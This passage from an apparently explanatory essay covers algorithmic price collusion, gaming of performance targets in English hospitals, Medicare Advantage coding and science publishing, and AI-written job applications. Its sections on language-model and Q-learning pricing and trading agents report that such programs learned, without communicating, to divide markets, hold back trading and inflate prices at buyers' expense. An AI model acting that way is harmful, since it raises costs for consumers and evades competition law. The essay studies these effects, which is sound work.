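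The study can't show how the software reached its prices or whether neighbouring stations used the same product. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from a single developer, a2i Systems, so one supplier might have given competitors similar pricing advice. Separate programs might instead have learned to compete less with each other. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

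### Language models need no long training

A firm can give a language model its sales figures and a written instruction to maximise profit, and the model can start setting prices at once. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says researchers began testing such models because this immediate start removes the objection that collusion takes too long to learn.

The experiments so far give some cause for concern. In a 2024 study that *Institutional AI* (2026) took as its starting point, language models that could remember earlier rounds ran firms selling several products. Without communicating, the firms divided up the market by specialising in different products. *Institutional AI* also reports a 2026 finding that online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the same biases in the language models shoppers used to choose what to buy. Consumers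 lost out although the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

Most of these markets are much simpler than real ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that experiments usually give every seller the same agent or a nearly identical one, while real firms use different models, different data and private instructions. In the price-forecasting experiments by Saxena and colleagues, models behaved differently when they interacted with unfamiliar ones. The same could well happen in pricing, which could make collusion weaker or stronger.

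### Landlords who share an adviser

Competitors who use the same software don't have to learn about one another by trial and error. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents for flats, using figures that landlords supply on their rents and occupancy. Tenants and the US Justice Department alleged that the recommendations each landlord received also drew on competitors' private figures.

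A landlord with empty flats would normally worry that rivals also have empty flats and are about to cut their rents. If the software has data showing that the rivals are nearly full, it can recommend holding out for a higher rent. The landlord may also expect competitors to hold out, because they use the same software. The Justice Department claimed that RealPage pushed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. Competition lawyers call this kind of arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion, because competitors can coordinate through a shared supplier, the hub, without meeting.

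The software's effect on rents is uncertain. The White House estimated in 2024 that such pricing tools had cost renters $3.8 billion in the previous year, as Williams (2025) reports in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage*. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the settlement fund in the tenants' class action will be divided using estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500 a month, that would be $30 to $195. No court has ruled that these overcharges happened. Any such estimate also has to separate the effect of shared data from the effect of better forecasting, and rents have no comparison as clear as the petrol stations without rivals.

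Defenders of the software give more weight to forecasting. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that algorithmic pricing lets firms respond faster to demand, which directs goods to the people who value them most and attracts new suppliers. This is a fair defence of landlords analysing public data and their own bookings, but a weaker one of their using competitors' private records.

By December 2026, two large parts of the litigation had ended in settlements:

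- **Justice Department against RealPage.** The department sued in August 2024 together with eight states. A judge approved their settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents and must not train its models on data from active leases. It paid no fine, admitted no wrongdoing and said it had already made or planned the changes. North Carolina is continuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.
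- **Tenants against landlords.** On October 15, 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers. They deny wrongdoing. Legal costs will take well over a third of the money, and tenants have until January 29, 2027 to claim. The tenants' claims against RealPage itself and the remaining landlords continue.

Because these cases settled, they leave open whether it is illegal for competitors to follow the same software's advice. The settlements also don't guarantee lower rents. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) found that competition among petrol retailers weakened after an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. A firm that can't see a price cut can't respond quickly, so it is in effect committed to its current price, and its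 rivals risk less by charging more. RealPage's settlement restricts the data behind all its customers' recommendations, so it may not have this side effect, but a rule that cuts off only one competitor's access to data could.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also weaken competition by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, both buy 3.33 units and earn about $11.10. If both buy only 2.5 units, each earns $12.50. The price then rises by only $5 instead of $6.67, so it is a worse guide to what the share is worth, and whoever sells to the speculators gets less.

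Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs would learn this restraint. In their simulations, each program was given an asset's value but not the other programs' orders. The programs' profits were above the competitive level but below that of a perfect cartel. Profits came closest to the cartel level when random trading by others was either very low or very high, for different reasons.

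When there is little random trading, a big price move is a good sign that somebody has traded aggressively. The programs learned to hold back while the price stayed in its usual range and to trade aggressively after it left, which temporarily lowered everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion by "artificial intelligence".

When there was a lot of random trading, the study found collusion through "artificial stupidity". Like the Q-learning investors in the mutual fund simulation, the programs gave up on good choices after unlucky losses, in this case on large orders. When a large order got lucky, the program kept using it, and later results corrected the inflated score. Over time, only cautious trades remained.

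More capable programs might do more damage. A second study tested programs that could plan ahead in a market with investors who buy when prices rise. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes how the programs responded to good news by pushing the price above the asset's value and then gradually selling to those investors. They did this without communicating, and it made prices more volatile. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds that this scheme should be hard to sustain, because each speculator is tempted to sell before the others once the bubble is large.

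Goldstein considers these results quite credible for real markets, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how a program behaves. But the laboratory differs from a real market in ways that affect what the program learns. Every speculator in the first study used the same algorithm with the same settings. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one millisecond per period, 20 million periods take less than one trading day, but 50 billion take more than eight years of trading, during which a real market would change many times.

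Dou and colleagues think traders might stick with simple algorithms, because a better one would prompt rivals to upgrade until nobody made much profit. That seems doubtful, since the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. In the contest experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, people also regularly overspent in races that left the group worse off.

### An accident that pays

Brown objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that programs can't collude without agreement or intent, because collusion means a secret agreement. This is mostly a dispute about a word, since customers pay the same price however collusion is defined. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" whenever programs reach prices above the competitive level, while acknowledging a narrower meaning in which the firms' behaviour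 jointly keeps prices up.

It isn't accidental steering in Manheim's sense either, because Manheim requires an actor to harm itself, and here the sellers gain while the buyers lose. Artificial stupidity is closer to the reverse, because each program makes a mistake and the combined mistakes make the programs' owners richer. The higher price can still be an unintended effect on a shared market, as long as the firms didn't choose the software to raise prices. A firm that tests ten programs and keeps the most profitable may unknowingly select one that avoids competition, because profit figures don't show why a program earned more.

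This difference changes which remedies can work. The four fishing villages would have stopped overfishing once they knew the total catch. Sellers who learn that their software has weakened competition have a strong incentive to keep using it, so any correction has to come from buyers, new competitors or the law.

The law has trouble with cases like these. Clark and Ershov explain that firms break existing rules if they agree to fix prices through software, but in most countries a firm can legally adopt pricing software on its own, even if prices rise. Authorities look for communication between firms because high prices can have many causes and managers' intentions cannot be observed directly. Goldstein suggests that this approach may have to change for algorithms. Authorities can inspect a program, and Calvano and colleagues propose that they demand copies and test them in a simulation of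 the industry. Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, firms already caught breaking competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. It also raised the possibility of making software suppliers liable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a price war after a forced price cut doesn't show that retaliation was keeping prices high. An inspector testing pricing programs would learn more by calculating whether any price cut would have been profitable. The inspector also needs to test together the programs that compete in the market. Calvano and colleagues' programs lost most of their profit gain when they were paired with a new program, so a program that keeps prices high in its own market could look competitive in a simulation with different ones.

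## What happens when many organisations are judged by the same number?

When an authority judges many organisations by the same number, each one's response can change what the others must do to keep up. A hospital that holds on to ambulances to protect its figures leaves fewer for everyone else. An insurer that records more illnesses can offer better benefits and attract its rivals' members. A laboratory that publishes more papers trains more young scientists, who learn its methods. But targets can also work as intended, and some of the best evidence comes from English hospitals.

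### Hospital waiting times in England

In 1997, some patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) waited more than 18 months for a planned operation. In 2000, the government promised to cut the maximum wait in England in stages, from 18 months to 6 months by the end of 2005. From 2001 it also published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital, and six of the nine key targets for the rating were about waiting. Managers of three-star hospitals gained more freedom, while managers of hospitals with no stars risked their jobs. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that twelve hospitals got no stars in 2001 and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

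In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared this system to Soviet factory production targets and looked for the same three types of gaming. The first is the ratchet effect. If this year's result sets next year's target, managers have a reason not to do too well. A wise Soviet director was said to fulfil the plan by 105 percent but never by 125 percent. The second is the threshold effect, in which performance crowds around the target because doing better earns nothing. English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns to do it, which left people in the countryside waiting longer.

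The third type, output distortion, means reaching the target by neglecting something that nobody measures, or by changing the record. Bevan and Hood found many examples:

| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Reach emergencies within 8 minutes | Recorded times of just over 8 minutes as just under |
| Deal with emergency department patients within 4 hours | Brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring |
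| Move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours | Put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds |
| See new eye patients quickly | Cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years |

Nobody knows how common this was, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations in 2002 and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and errors of some kind at 19. Carelessness was therefore probably more common than fraud.

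Some of the gaming made other organisations' targets harder to meet. A few hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. An ambulance parked outside a hospital can't answer a call, so protecting the hospital's four-hour figure worsened the ambulance service's eight-minute figure. Suppose a city has 20 ambulances and five hospitals. If one hospital keeps two ambulances waiting, response times hardly change, but if all five do it, half the fleet is unavailable. No hospital wanted seriously ill people to wait longer for help, but Bevan and Hood think some may have.

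Gaming can also spread because honest reporting puts managers at a disadvantage. Bevan and Hood distinguish managers who report their own failures, managers who try honestly but don't advertise failure, managers who share the government's aims but game the figures when they can, and a few who reject those aims and hide what they are doing. If a manager who fiddles the figures gets three stars and an honest neighbour gets none, the neighbour has a reason to start gaming too. Bevan and Hood call this a "Gresham's law" of gaming, after the rule that bad money drives out good. They believe the star ratings increased the share of gamers, but they had no yearly count to prove it. Ministers had little reason to seek one, since an audit could only make their successes look smaller.

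This pressure has limits, because every hospital can bring its longest wait below 12 months, and one hospital's success doesn't make another miss the target.

### Comparing England with Scotland and Wales

Comparing England with Scotland and Wales is one way to check whether English patients really waited less. In 1999 Scotland and Wales took control of their own health services, which until then had followed broadly the same policies as England's. Spending rose in all three countries. Scotland kept a 12-month waiting-time guarantee but didn't publish waiting times for each hospital or punish managers who broke the guarantee. Wales also had targets but no star ratings, and people in its health service believed that hospitals got extra money if they missed their targets.

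By March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment. The figure was 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the share of English patients waiting more than six months fell by about 20 percent, the share waiting more than nine months by about 35 percent, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60 percent.

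They also found that Scotland's published figures were misleading. Scottish hospitals gave a special code to patients who had put off treatment, were temporarily unavailable or had low priority, and the published figures left these patients out. In December 2002 they made up 28 percent of everyone waiting. Scotland appeared to have kept its 12-month guarantee but would have failed under English rules, so weak sanctions don't guarantee honest figures.

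In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), the same researchers, Propper, Sutton and colleagues, then looked for side effects in the records of treated patients, which neither government used to check its targets. Compared with Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals admitted 11 percent more patients for planned treatment, and emergency admissions didn't fall. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission also fell relative to Scotland, by 0.33 percentage points.

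Hospitals under more pressure to meet the waiting-time target admitted more patients, but they also made more questionable changes to their waiting lists. Propper and colleagues measured pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients whose waits would exceed the target unless they were treated within three months. Each quarter, a hospital near the top of this scale admitted about 400 more patients than one near the bottom. It also removed about 180 more from its list and suspended about 70 more, whose waiting time then stopped counting. Some removals are proper, for example when a patient has died or gone elsewhere. Propper and colleagues found no sign that these changes harmed patients, but their measures covered only people who were eventually treated, so they would miss anyone wrongly removed from a list.

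Besley and colleagues' comparison with Wales also shows large falls in long waits. They estimate that in a typical English hospital the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits beyond each limit, and that the 9-month target cut the number of patients waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67 percent. But after the first two targets, more patients waited between three and nine months. Hospitals seem to have treated people near the limit first and left others until they approached it too. This reordering made the average wait up to a month longer in the first two years, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

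The Scottish comparison found no clear evidence of reordering, but it tested only whether urgent cases were still admitted within two weeks. The share admitted in that time did fall in England, but the decline began before the targets, so Propper and colleagues couldn't attribute it to the targets. Both results could be right if hospitals mostly delayed patients who were neither urgent nor close to the limit.

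Patients' accounts suggest that emergency departments improved by less than they reported. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had. Two years earlier the survey figure was 69 percent, so patients' accounts also show some improvement.

Later figures for planned operations are less encouraging. A study by Marques and colleagues (2014), quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, found that official waits fell sharply between 2006 and 2009 but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with short official waits had spent longer having tests and appointments before they joined the official list. The star ratings had ended by then, so this doesn't undo the earlier results, but it shows why the point from which a wait is counted matters as much as the limit.

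### Paying insurers more for sicker patients

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for older people and some younger people with disabilities. In 2025, 55 percent of those eligible for a private Medicare Advantage plan were in one. The government pays these plans a fixed amount for each member. If that amount were the same for everybody, a plan could profit by avoiding sick people, so Medicare multiplies the plan's base rate by a risk score for each member. The score predicts how much the member's care will cost compared with the average person in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. It depends on facts such as age and sex, and on the diagnoses the plan submitted for the previous year.

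A Medicare Advantage plan can receive much more money for a patient by recording one more diagnosis. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. In 2022 a plan would have received $8,010 a year for him, or $11,630 if it had also recorded vascular disease.

Plans therefore look hard for diagnoses, sending staff to assess members' health and searching old medical records for conditions that nobody submitted. Doctors in traditional Medicare mostly earn money for procedures, so they have little reason to write down every condition. As a result, the same person tends to look sicker on paper after joining a private plan. MedPAC calls this difference coding intensity.

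The extra diagnoses may be false, but accurate ones can also lead to overpayment. Medicare sets the value of each diagnosis using the records of patients in traditional Medicare. If their doctors fail to record a condition, the cost of treating it gets added to the value of the conditions they do record. A plan that records every condition accurately is then paid too much, because the payment for each diagnosis already includes part of the cost of treating the others. This is still gaming by the definition used here, even if every diagnosis is true, because the score rises while the patients are no sicker.

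To offset the extra coding, Medicare cuts every plan's risk scores by the same percentage. The law requires a cut of at least 5.9 percent, and Medicare has never cut more than that.

Now take two plans with identical patients, who would have an average score of 1.00 in traditional Medicare. One plan codes them at 1.00 and the other at 1.10. After the cut, their scores are 1.00 × 0.941 = 0.941 and 1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035. If a score of 1.00 is worth $1,000 a month, they receive the following amounts for each patient:

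| Cut | Plan coding at 1.00 | Plan coding at 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 5.9 percent | $941 | $1,035 |
| 9.3 percent | $907 | $998 |

The plan that codes like traditional Medicare loses $59 a month on each patient, while the other still gains $35. A plan has to code about 6.3 percent above traditional Medicare to get back to $1,000. The last row shows the cut that MedPAC estimates would fully offset the extra coding in 2026. That cut would make the second plan's payment almost exactly correct, but it would take another $34 from the first. In every row, a plan that moves from 1.00 to 1.10 raises its payment by 10 percent.

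If Medicare adjusted the cut to bring the average score back to 1.00, each plan that began to code more would increase the pressure on the rest. Suppose there are ten plans of equal size. When the first raises its scores to 1.10, the average rises to 1.01, and after the cut that plan gets 1.089 and the other nine get 0.990. They might not notice a loss of 1 percent. Once nine plans have raised their scores, the tenth gets only 0.917. If it raises its scores too, all ten are back at 1.00, but each has paid for the record searches needed to raise them. Tullock's contests describe this kind of costly competition that leaves no one ahead.

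In practice the cut has stayed at 5.9 percent since 2018. Much of the pressure to raise scores comes from competition for members, because plans use part of their payments for extra benefits such as dental care or lower charges. MedPAC illustrates this with three imaginary plans that cover the same people at the same expected cost of $900 a month. Plan A has a score of 0.97 and can spend $15 a month per member on extras. Plan B has inflated its score to 1.03 and can spend $52. Plan Z has a score of 0.97 and the highest quality rating, which earns it a bonus, but it can spend only $49. Members who compare benefits would choose Plan B, so a plan would attract more of them by recording more diagnoses than by providing better care.

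The coding gap between private plans and traditional Medicare is shrinking. MedPAC estimates that coding raised private plans' scores by 17 percent in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024, and projects 12 percent for 2025 and 10 percent for 2026. After the 5.9 percent cut, about 4 percent remains in 2026, which will cost Medicare $22 billion. The gap is shrinking mainly because of V28, a new scoring formula that Medicare phased in between 2024 and 2026. It drops some diagnoses that plans recorded far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and pays the same for diabetes with or without complications. The projection may be too low, because it doesn't specifically account for plans learning which diagnoses pay best under the new formula.

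Differences between plans remain large. In 2024, eight insurers coded more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare on average. About half of all insurers coded so little that the cut left them worse off, but they had only 16 percent of members. The insurers that gained from their coding were therefore about five times as large on average. Coding may have helped them grow, or large companies may find it easier to pay for record searches.

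These estimates are disputed. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that puts the extra coding at only 1.5 to 2 percent. If that is the figure before the cut, Medicare is taking back too much. If it is what remains after the cut, it is at most half of MedPAC's 4 percent. MedPAC assumes that people in private plans and traditional Medicare are equally ill on average if they match on age, sex, poverty-related benefits and whether they live in an institution. That could be wrong, since people choose which kind of Medicare to join. But other researchers have reached estimates close to MedPAC's or slightly higher. One study applied MedPAC's method to different data and put the extra coding at 17.4 percent in 2021. Another used a different method, following people who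 switched from traditional Medicare to private plans, and found 18.6 percent for the same year. Anyone defending a much lower figure has to explain why this second method also found so much extra coding.

The evidence that honest plans copy the others is weaker. The researchers who applied MedPAC's method to different data found that extra coding was only about 10 percent in 2016, so it rose quickly after that, as it would if plans were copying each other. But the average would also rise if heavy coders attracted more members, or if each plan found the same opportunity independently.

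### Laboratories that publish more

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, a 2016 paper by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, models how scientific standards can fall without any laboratory deciding to lower them. In the model, the laboratories that publish most have the most successors, which inherit their methods.

The simulation has 100 laboratories, and only one in ten of the new ideas they test is true. Each laboratory has a statistical power W, the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. It also has a level of effort e, from 1 to 100, which stands for the care it takes. Its false-positive rate, the chance that it finds an effect that doesn't exist, is

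W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort means fewer false findings but takes time. A laboratory with effort e has a probability of 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e of starting a new study in a given period. Only positive results of new studies count as publications.

With W at 0.8, these formulas give the following results over 100 periods for a careful laboratory and one that makes the least possible effort:

| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
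|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62.5 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 5 percent | 67 percent |
| True findings | 5 | 8 |
| False findings | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36 percent | 88 percent |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much. It even makes more true discoveries, though nobody could tell them from the false ones.

At regular intervals an old laboratory closes, and the one with the best record in a random sample of ten founds a new one with nearly the same methods. Laboratories start with an effort of 75. Small random changes make some successors slightly less careful, and these publish slightly more. Over many generations, effort falls to almost nothing. A laboratory that keeps its effort at 75 publishes as much as before, which at first is enough to compete with the other nine in a sample. Once the others publish several times as much, its methods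 are very unlikely to survive.

Having laboratories check one another's results slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories repeat published studies, and when a repetition failed, they penalised the original laboratory 100 times as much as they rewarded a new finding. Careless laboratories that were caught did very badly. But only the most successful laboratory in each sample founded a new one, and a careless laboratory that had escaped checking could easily be the most successful.

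Smaldino and McElreath also collected reviews of statistical power in psychology and related fields going back to 1960, and found that the average study had only about a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect. Power had not improved in half a century, although methodologists had complained about it throughout. This suggests that something rewards small, weak studies. It is weaker support for the simulation, because methods get steadily worse in the simulation, while real power stayed about the same.

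The result depends on several strong assumptions. Employers in the model see how much a laboratory publishes but learn nothing about its methods, and journals accept false findings as readily as true ones. The model also leaves out scientists' ability to get better at choosing what to test. Stewart and Plotkin (2021), in *The Natural Selection of Good Science*, let laboratories spend effort on theory, which helped them find ideas that were more likely to be true. High standards could then survive and false findings became rare, even if nobody repeated any studies. Pressure to publish may therefore do the most damage in fields where theory gives little guidance about which ideas are worth testing.

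### Do targets do more harm than good?

Whether a target did more harm than good depends partly on what would have happened without it, so even a long list of gaming cases can't settle the question. A comparison with Scotland and Wales suggests that without targets, many more people in England would have waited over a year. Propper and colleagues valued the reduction in time spent waiting beyond six months at about £58 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the NHS budget. They left out any benefit to patients with shorter waits and any harm from gaming.

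The research could miss serious harm of this kind. The eye patients who lost their sight, for example, would not have changed a hospital's death rate. Star ratings also gave patients little information about the rest of a hospital's work. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. The evidence supports the claim that the targets shortened long waits without a measurable rise in deaths, but not the broader claim that they improved care as a whole.

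The comparisons also can't separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the published ratings and the threat of dismissal, since England introduced them together. Extra money probably helped, but Wales had similar funding increases without similar results. Propper and colleagues suggest that the targets worked partly because NHS staff agreed that waits were too long, and because the government announced the limits years ahead, giving hospitals time to reorganise. Besley and colleagues add that the star ratings also depended on inspections and other measures of care, so a hospital that neglected everything except waiting times could lose stars.

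A second comparison comes from Wales, which stopped publishing league tables of secondary schools in 2001 while England continued. Bevan and Wilson (2013) argue in *Does 'naming and shaming' work for schools and hospitals?* that public rankings improved results in both. Their summary, the University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, reports that Welsh pupils' results fell behind by almost two exam grades per pupil per year, and that the weakest schools fell furthest behind. The researchers found no sign that gaming by English schools explained the difference. But they measured success by the same kind of exam results that the league tables reward, so the study can't show how much more English pupils learned.

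Unlike the other measures, the English waiting-time targets measured something that matters to patients in itself. A hospital that treats more people and shortens its list has done what the government wanted. Risk scores measure their goal less directly, but without them insurers would profit from turning sick people away, so it makes more sense to improve the formula than to abolish it. A count of publications is harder to defend. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, 60 of the most productive laboratory's 68 findings are wrong.

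## What happens when people on both sides of a procedure use AI?

Employers, insurers and funding agencies ask for things in writing partly because the effort limits how many people apply and suggests that those who do are serious. When AI does the writing, readers may receive more text than they can handle and learn less from each document. These problems need different remedies. A limit on applications can reduce the volume, but an employer would still struggle to find the best applicant if anyone could produce an excellent letter in seconds.

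Readers then change how they judge, often with AI of their own, and this affects people who never used it.

### Why a letter had to cost something

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can convey information, an idea economists call costly signalling. Suppose an employer will pay $100 more to an applicant it believes is good. Each extra unit of quality in a cover letter takes a good applicant $3 worth of effort and a weak applicant $5 worth. A letter of quality 20 would take the weak applicant $100 worth of effort, which cancels out the higher pay. The same letter takes the good applicant $60 worth, leaving them $40 ahead. The employer can therefore trust the letter as a sign of a good applicant, even if the job involves no writing.

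In Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulated scores, each person has a true score, the one they would get without gaming. A costly signal can be informative without any such score, because all its information comes from being harder for some people to send than for others.

Now suppose AI reduces the cost per unit of quality to $2 for the weak applicant and $1.60 for the good one. The weak applicant can afford a letter of quality 50 for $100, so the good applicant has to reach 50 to stand out, which costs $80. That is $20 more than before, even though writing is cheaper, because the good applicant's cost per unit has risen from 60 to 80 percent of the weak one's. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that AI assistance in this kind of market can leave people worse off overall, even when employers can still tell who is good.

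The quality of a cover letter also has a limit. If nobody can write one of quality 50, or if AI makes writing letters effortless for everyone, the good applicant can't stand out through the letter.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this breakdown on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each application consisted of a price and a short proposal. The site also recorded when workers opened an advert and when they applied, and the time between the two gave a rough measure of effort. Even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on each application.

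The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the advert. Workers who pasted almost the same text into several applications got no credit for tailoring.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a much better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
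| Price cut that helps as much as a much better reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each point of proposal score | 1.7 percentage points | None |

("Much better" here means one standard deviation higher.)

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application usually wrote a more closely tailored proposal, and if they got the job, they were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Time spent still predicted good work in 2024, but employers can't see how long a worker spent, and proposals had become a poor guide to it. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers predict who would do the job well.

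To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the price and the time spent on the application. Then they simulated the same market without proposals. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers ended up about as well off as before, because they paid less for worse work.

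Able but expensive workers lost the most. They were hired 24 percent less often because they could no longer justify their price. Better workers on this site tended to have somewhat higher costs, so competing on price favoured weaker ones. If the better workers had been cheaper, losing the letters would have done much less damage.

These hires are simulated, and the simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, although employers still gave them some weight in 2024. The ability estimates also depend on the model being right about why people spend time on applications. The simulation leaves out any help that AI gives with the coding itself.

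On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a proposal for them. A second study, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), covers 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 programming and marketing jobs in the months before and after. Once the button was available, the link between a well-tailored proposal and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent. It weakened by 70 percent for proposals written with the button and by 36 percent for the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, but a worker who still wrote every proposal by hand would also have gained less from tailoring it.

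Employers relied more on workers' records instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply became 22 percent stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or pay. Their data end five months after the launch, so wages could have fallen later, but the 5 percent drop has so far appeared only in the simulation.

### Twice as many applications

In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. They estimate from clicks and rankings that employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 after, which is more applications but a smaller share of the total.

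Applications grew while the share of jobs that led to a hire hardly changed, so each application's chance of success fell by 55 percent. A worker who wants as much work as before now has to apply for more than twice as many jobs, which increases competition for everyone. Most of the growth in applications came from more people applying, though, and AI may not be the only thing that attracted them.

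Limiting applications is the obvious response, but it does little to control volume if people can pay for a higher limit. Freelancer.com already had such a limit when the AI button appeared. Free members could apply for 6 jobs a month, but for $8.95 they could apply for 100.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, set a stricter limit. In July 2025 it announced that it would accept at most six grant applications a year from any one lead researcher, starting in late September. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency also said it would not treat applications substantially written by AI as the applicant's own ideas. Staff can easily enforce the cap by counting applications, but the authorship rule is much harder to enforce because software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable. Even if perfectly enforced,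 the cap only limits reviewers' workload and doesn't help them tell which of a researcher's six proposals reflects months of thought.

In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters at ordinary companies described an escalating cycle in which AI made applying easier, recruiters responded by using AI to filter applications, and candidates used AI to get past the filters. Some recruiters also relied on a "gut check" and grew suspicious of applications that matched the job description too closely, so they could mistake an honest candidate who fits the job perfectly for a fake. These accounts reflect recruiters' beliefs about applicants, which may overstate how many applicants use AI.

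### Does cheap writing let new people in?

A written application can exclude people who would do the job well but write poorly, work in a second language or have little time. AI could help these people most, and some evidence suggests it does. On Freelancer.com, workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored improved the most when they got the AI button. Newcomers who had never won a job on the site also went from 13 to 21 percent of applications after ChatGPT's release.

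The most encouraging result comes from older software that mainly corrects spelling and grammar. Wiles and others, cited by Cui and colleagues, found that this help got more people hired without making employers less satisfied. If the better writing had led employers to choose worse workers, satisfaction should have dropped.

But better letters don't always lead to more interviews. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but did not win them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. A lack of polish may not have been the main barrier on Freelancer.com either. Galdin and Silbert scored tailoring separately from general qualities such as clear English, a professional tone and mentioning relevant experience. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for tailoring, but the general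 qualities made no significant difference to what they would pay.

When employers stop trusting letters and look at reputation instead, newcomers face another difficulty because they haven't had a chance to build one. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) suggests that employers could end up relying almost entirely on credentials. In its model, applicants with equal credentials differ in how easily they can manipulate the rest of their application, and the larger those differences are, the closer the best hiring rule comes to ignoring that part. The paper proposes admitting people with strong credentials directly and letting some of the others qualify through the rest of their application, which would leave a narrow way in for people without a record.

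Whether it helps to make letters easier to write also depends on what the writer wants. Someone competing with 60 others has a strong reason to use AI to look as good as possible. But someone choosing between several kinds of work may want to explain which kind would suit them, in which case a clearer letter helps both sides. Galdin and Silbert expect AI to improve matching in less crowded markets for this reason.

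### Hospital bills

American hospitals increasingly use AI to document care and prepare bills. AI scribes listen to doctor-patient conversations and write the notes. Other tools search patients' records for diagnoses the hospital can bill for. Insurers usually pay a fixed amount for each type of hospital stay, and more if the hospital records a complication, so a more detailed record can bring in more money for the same treatment.

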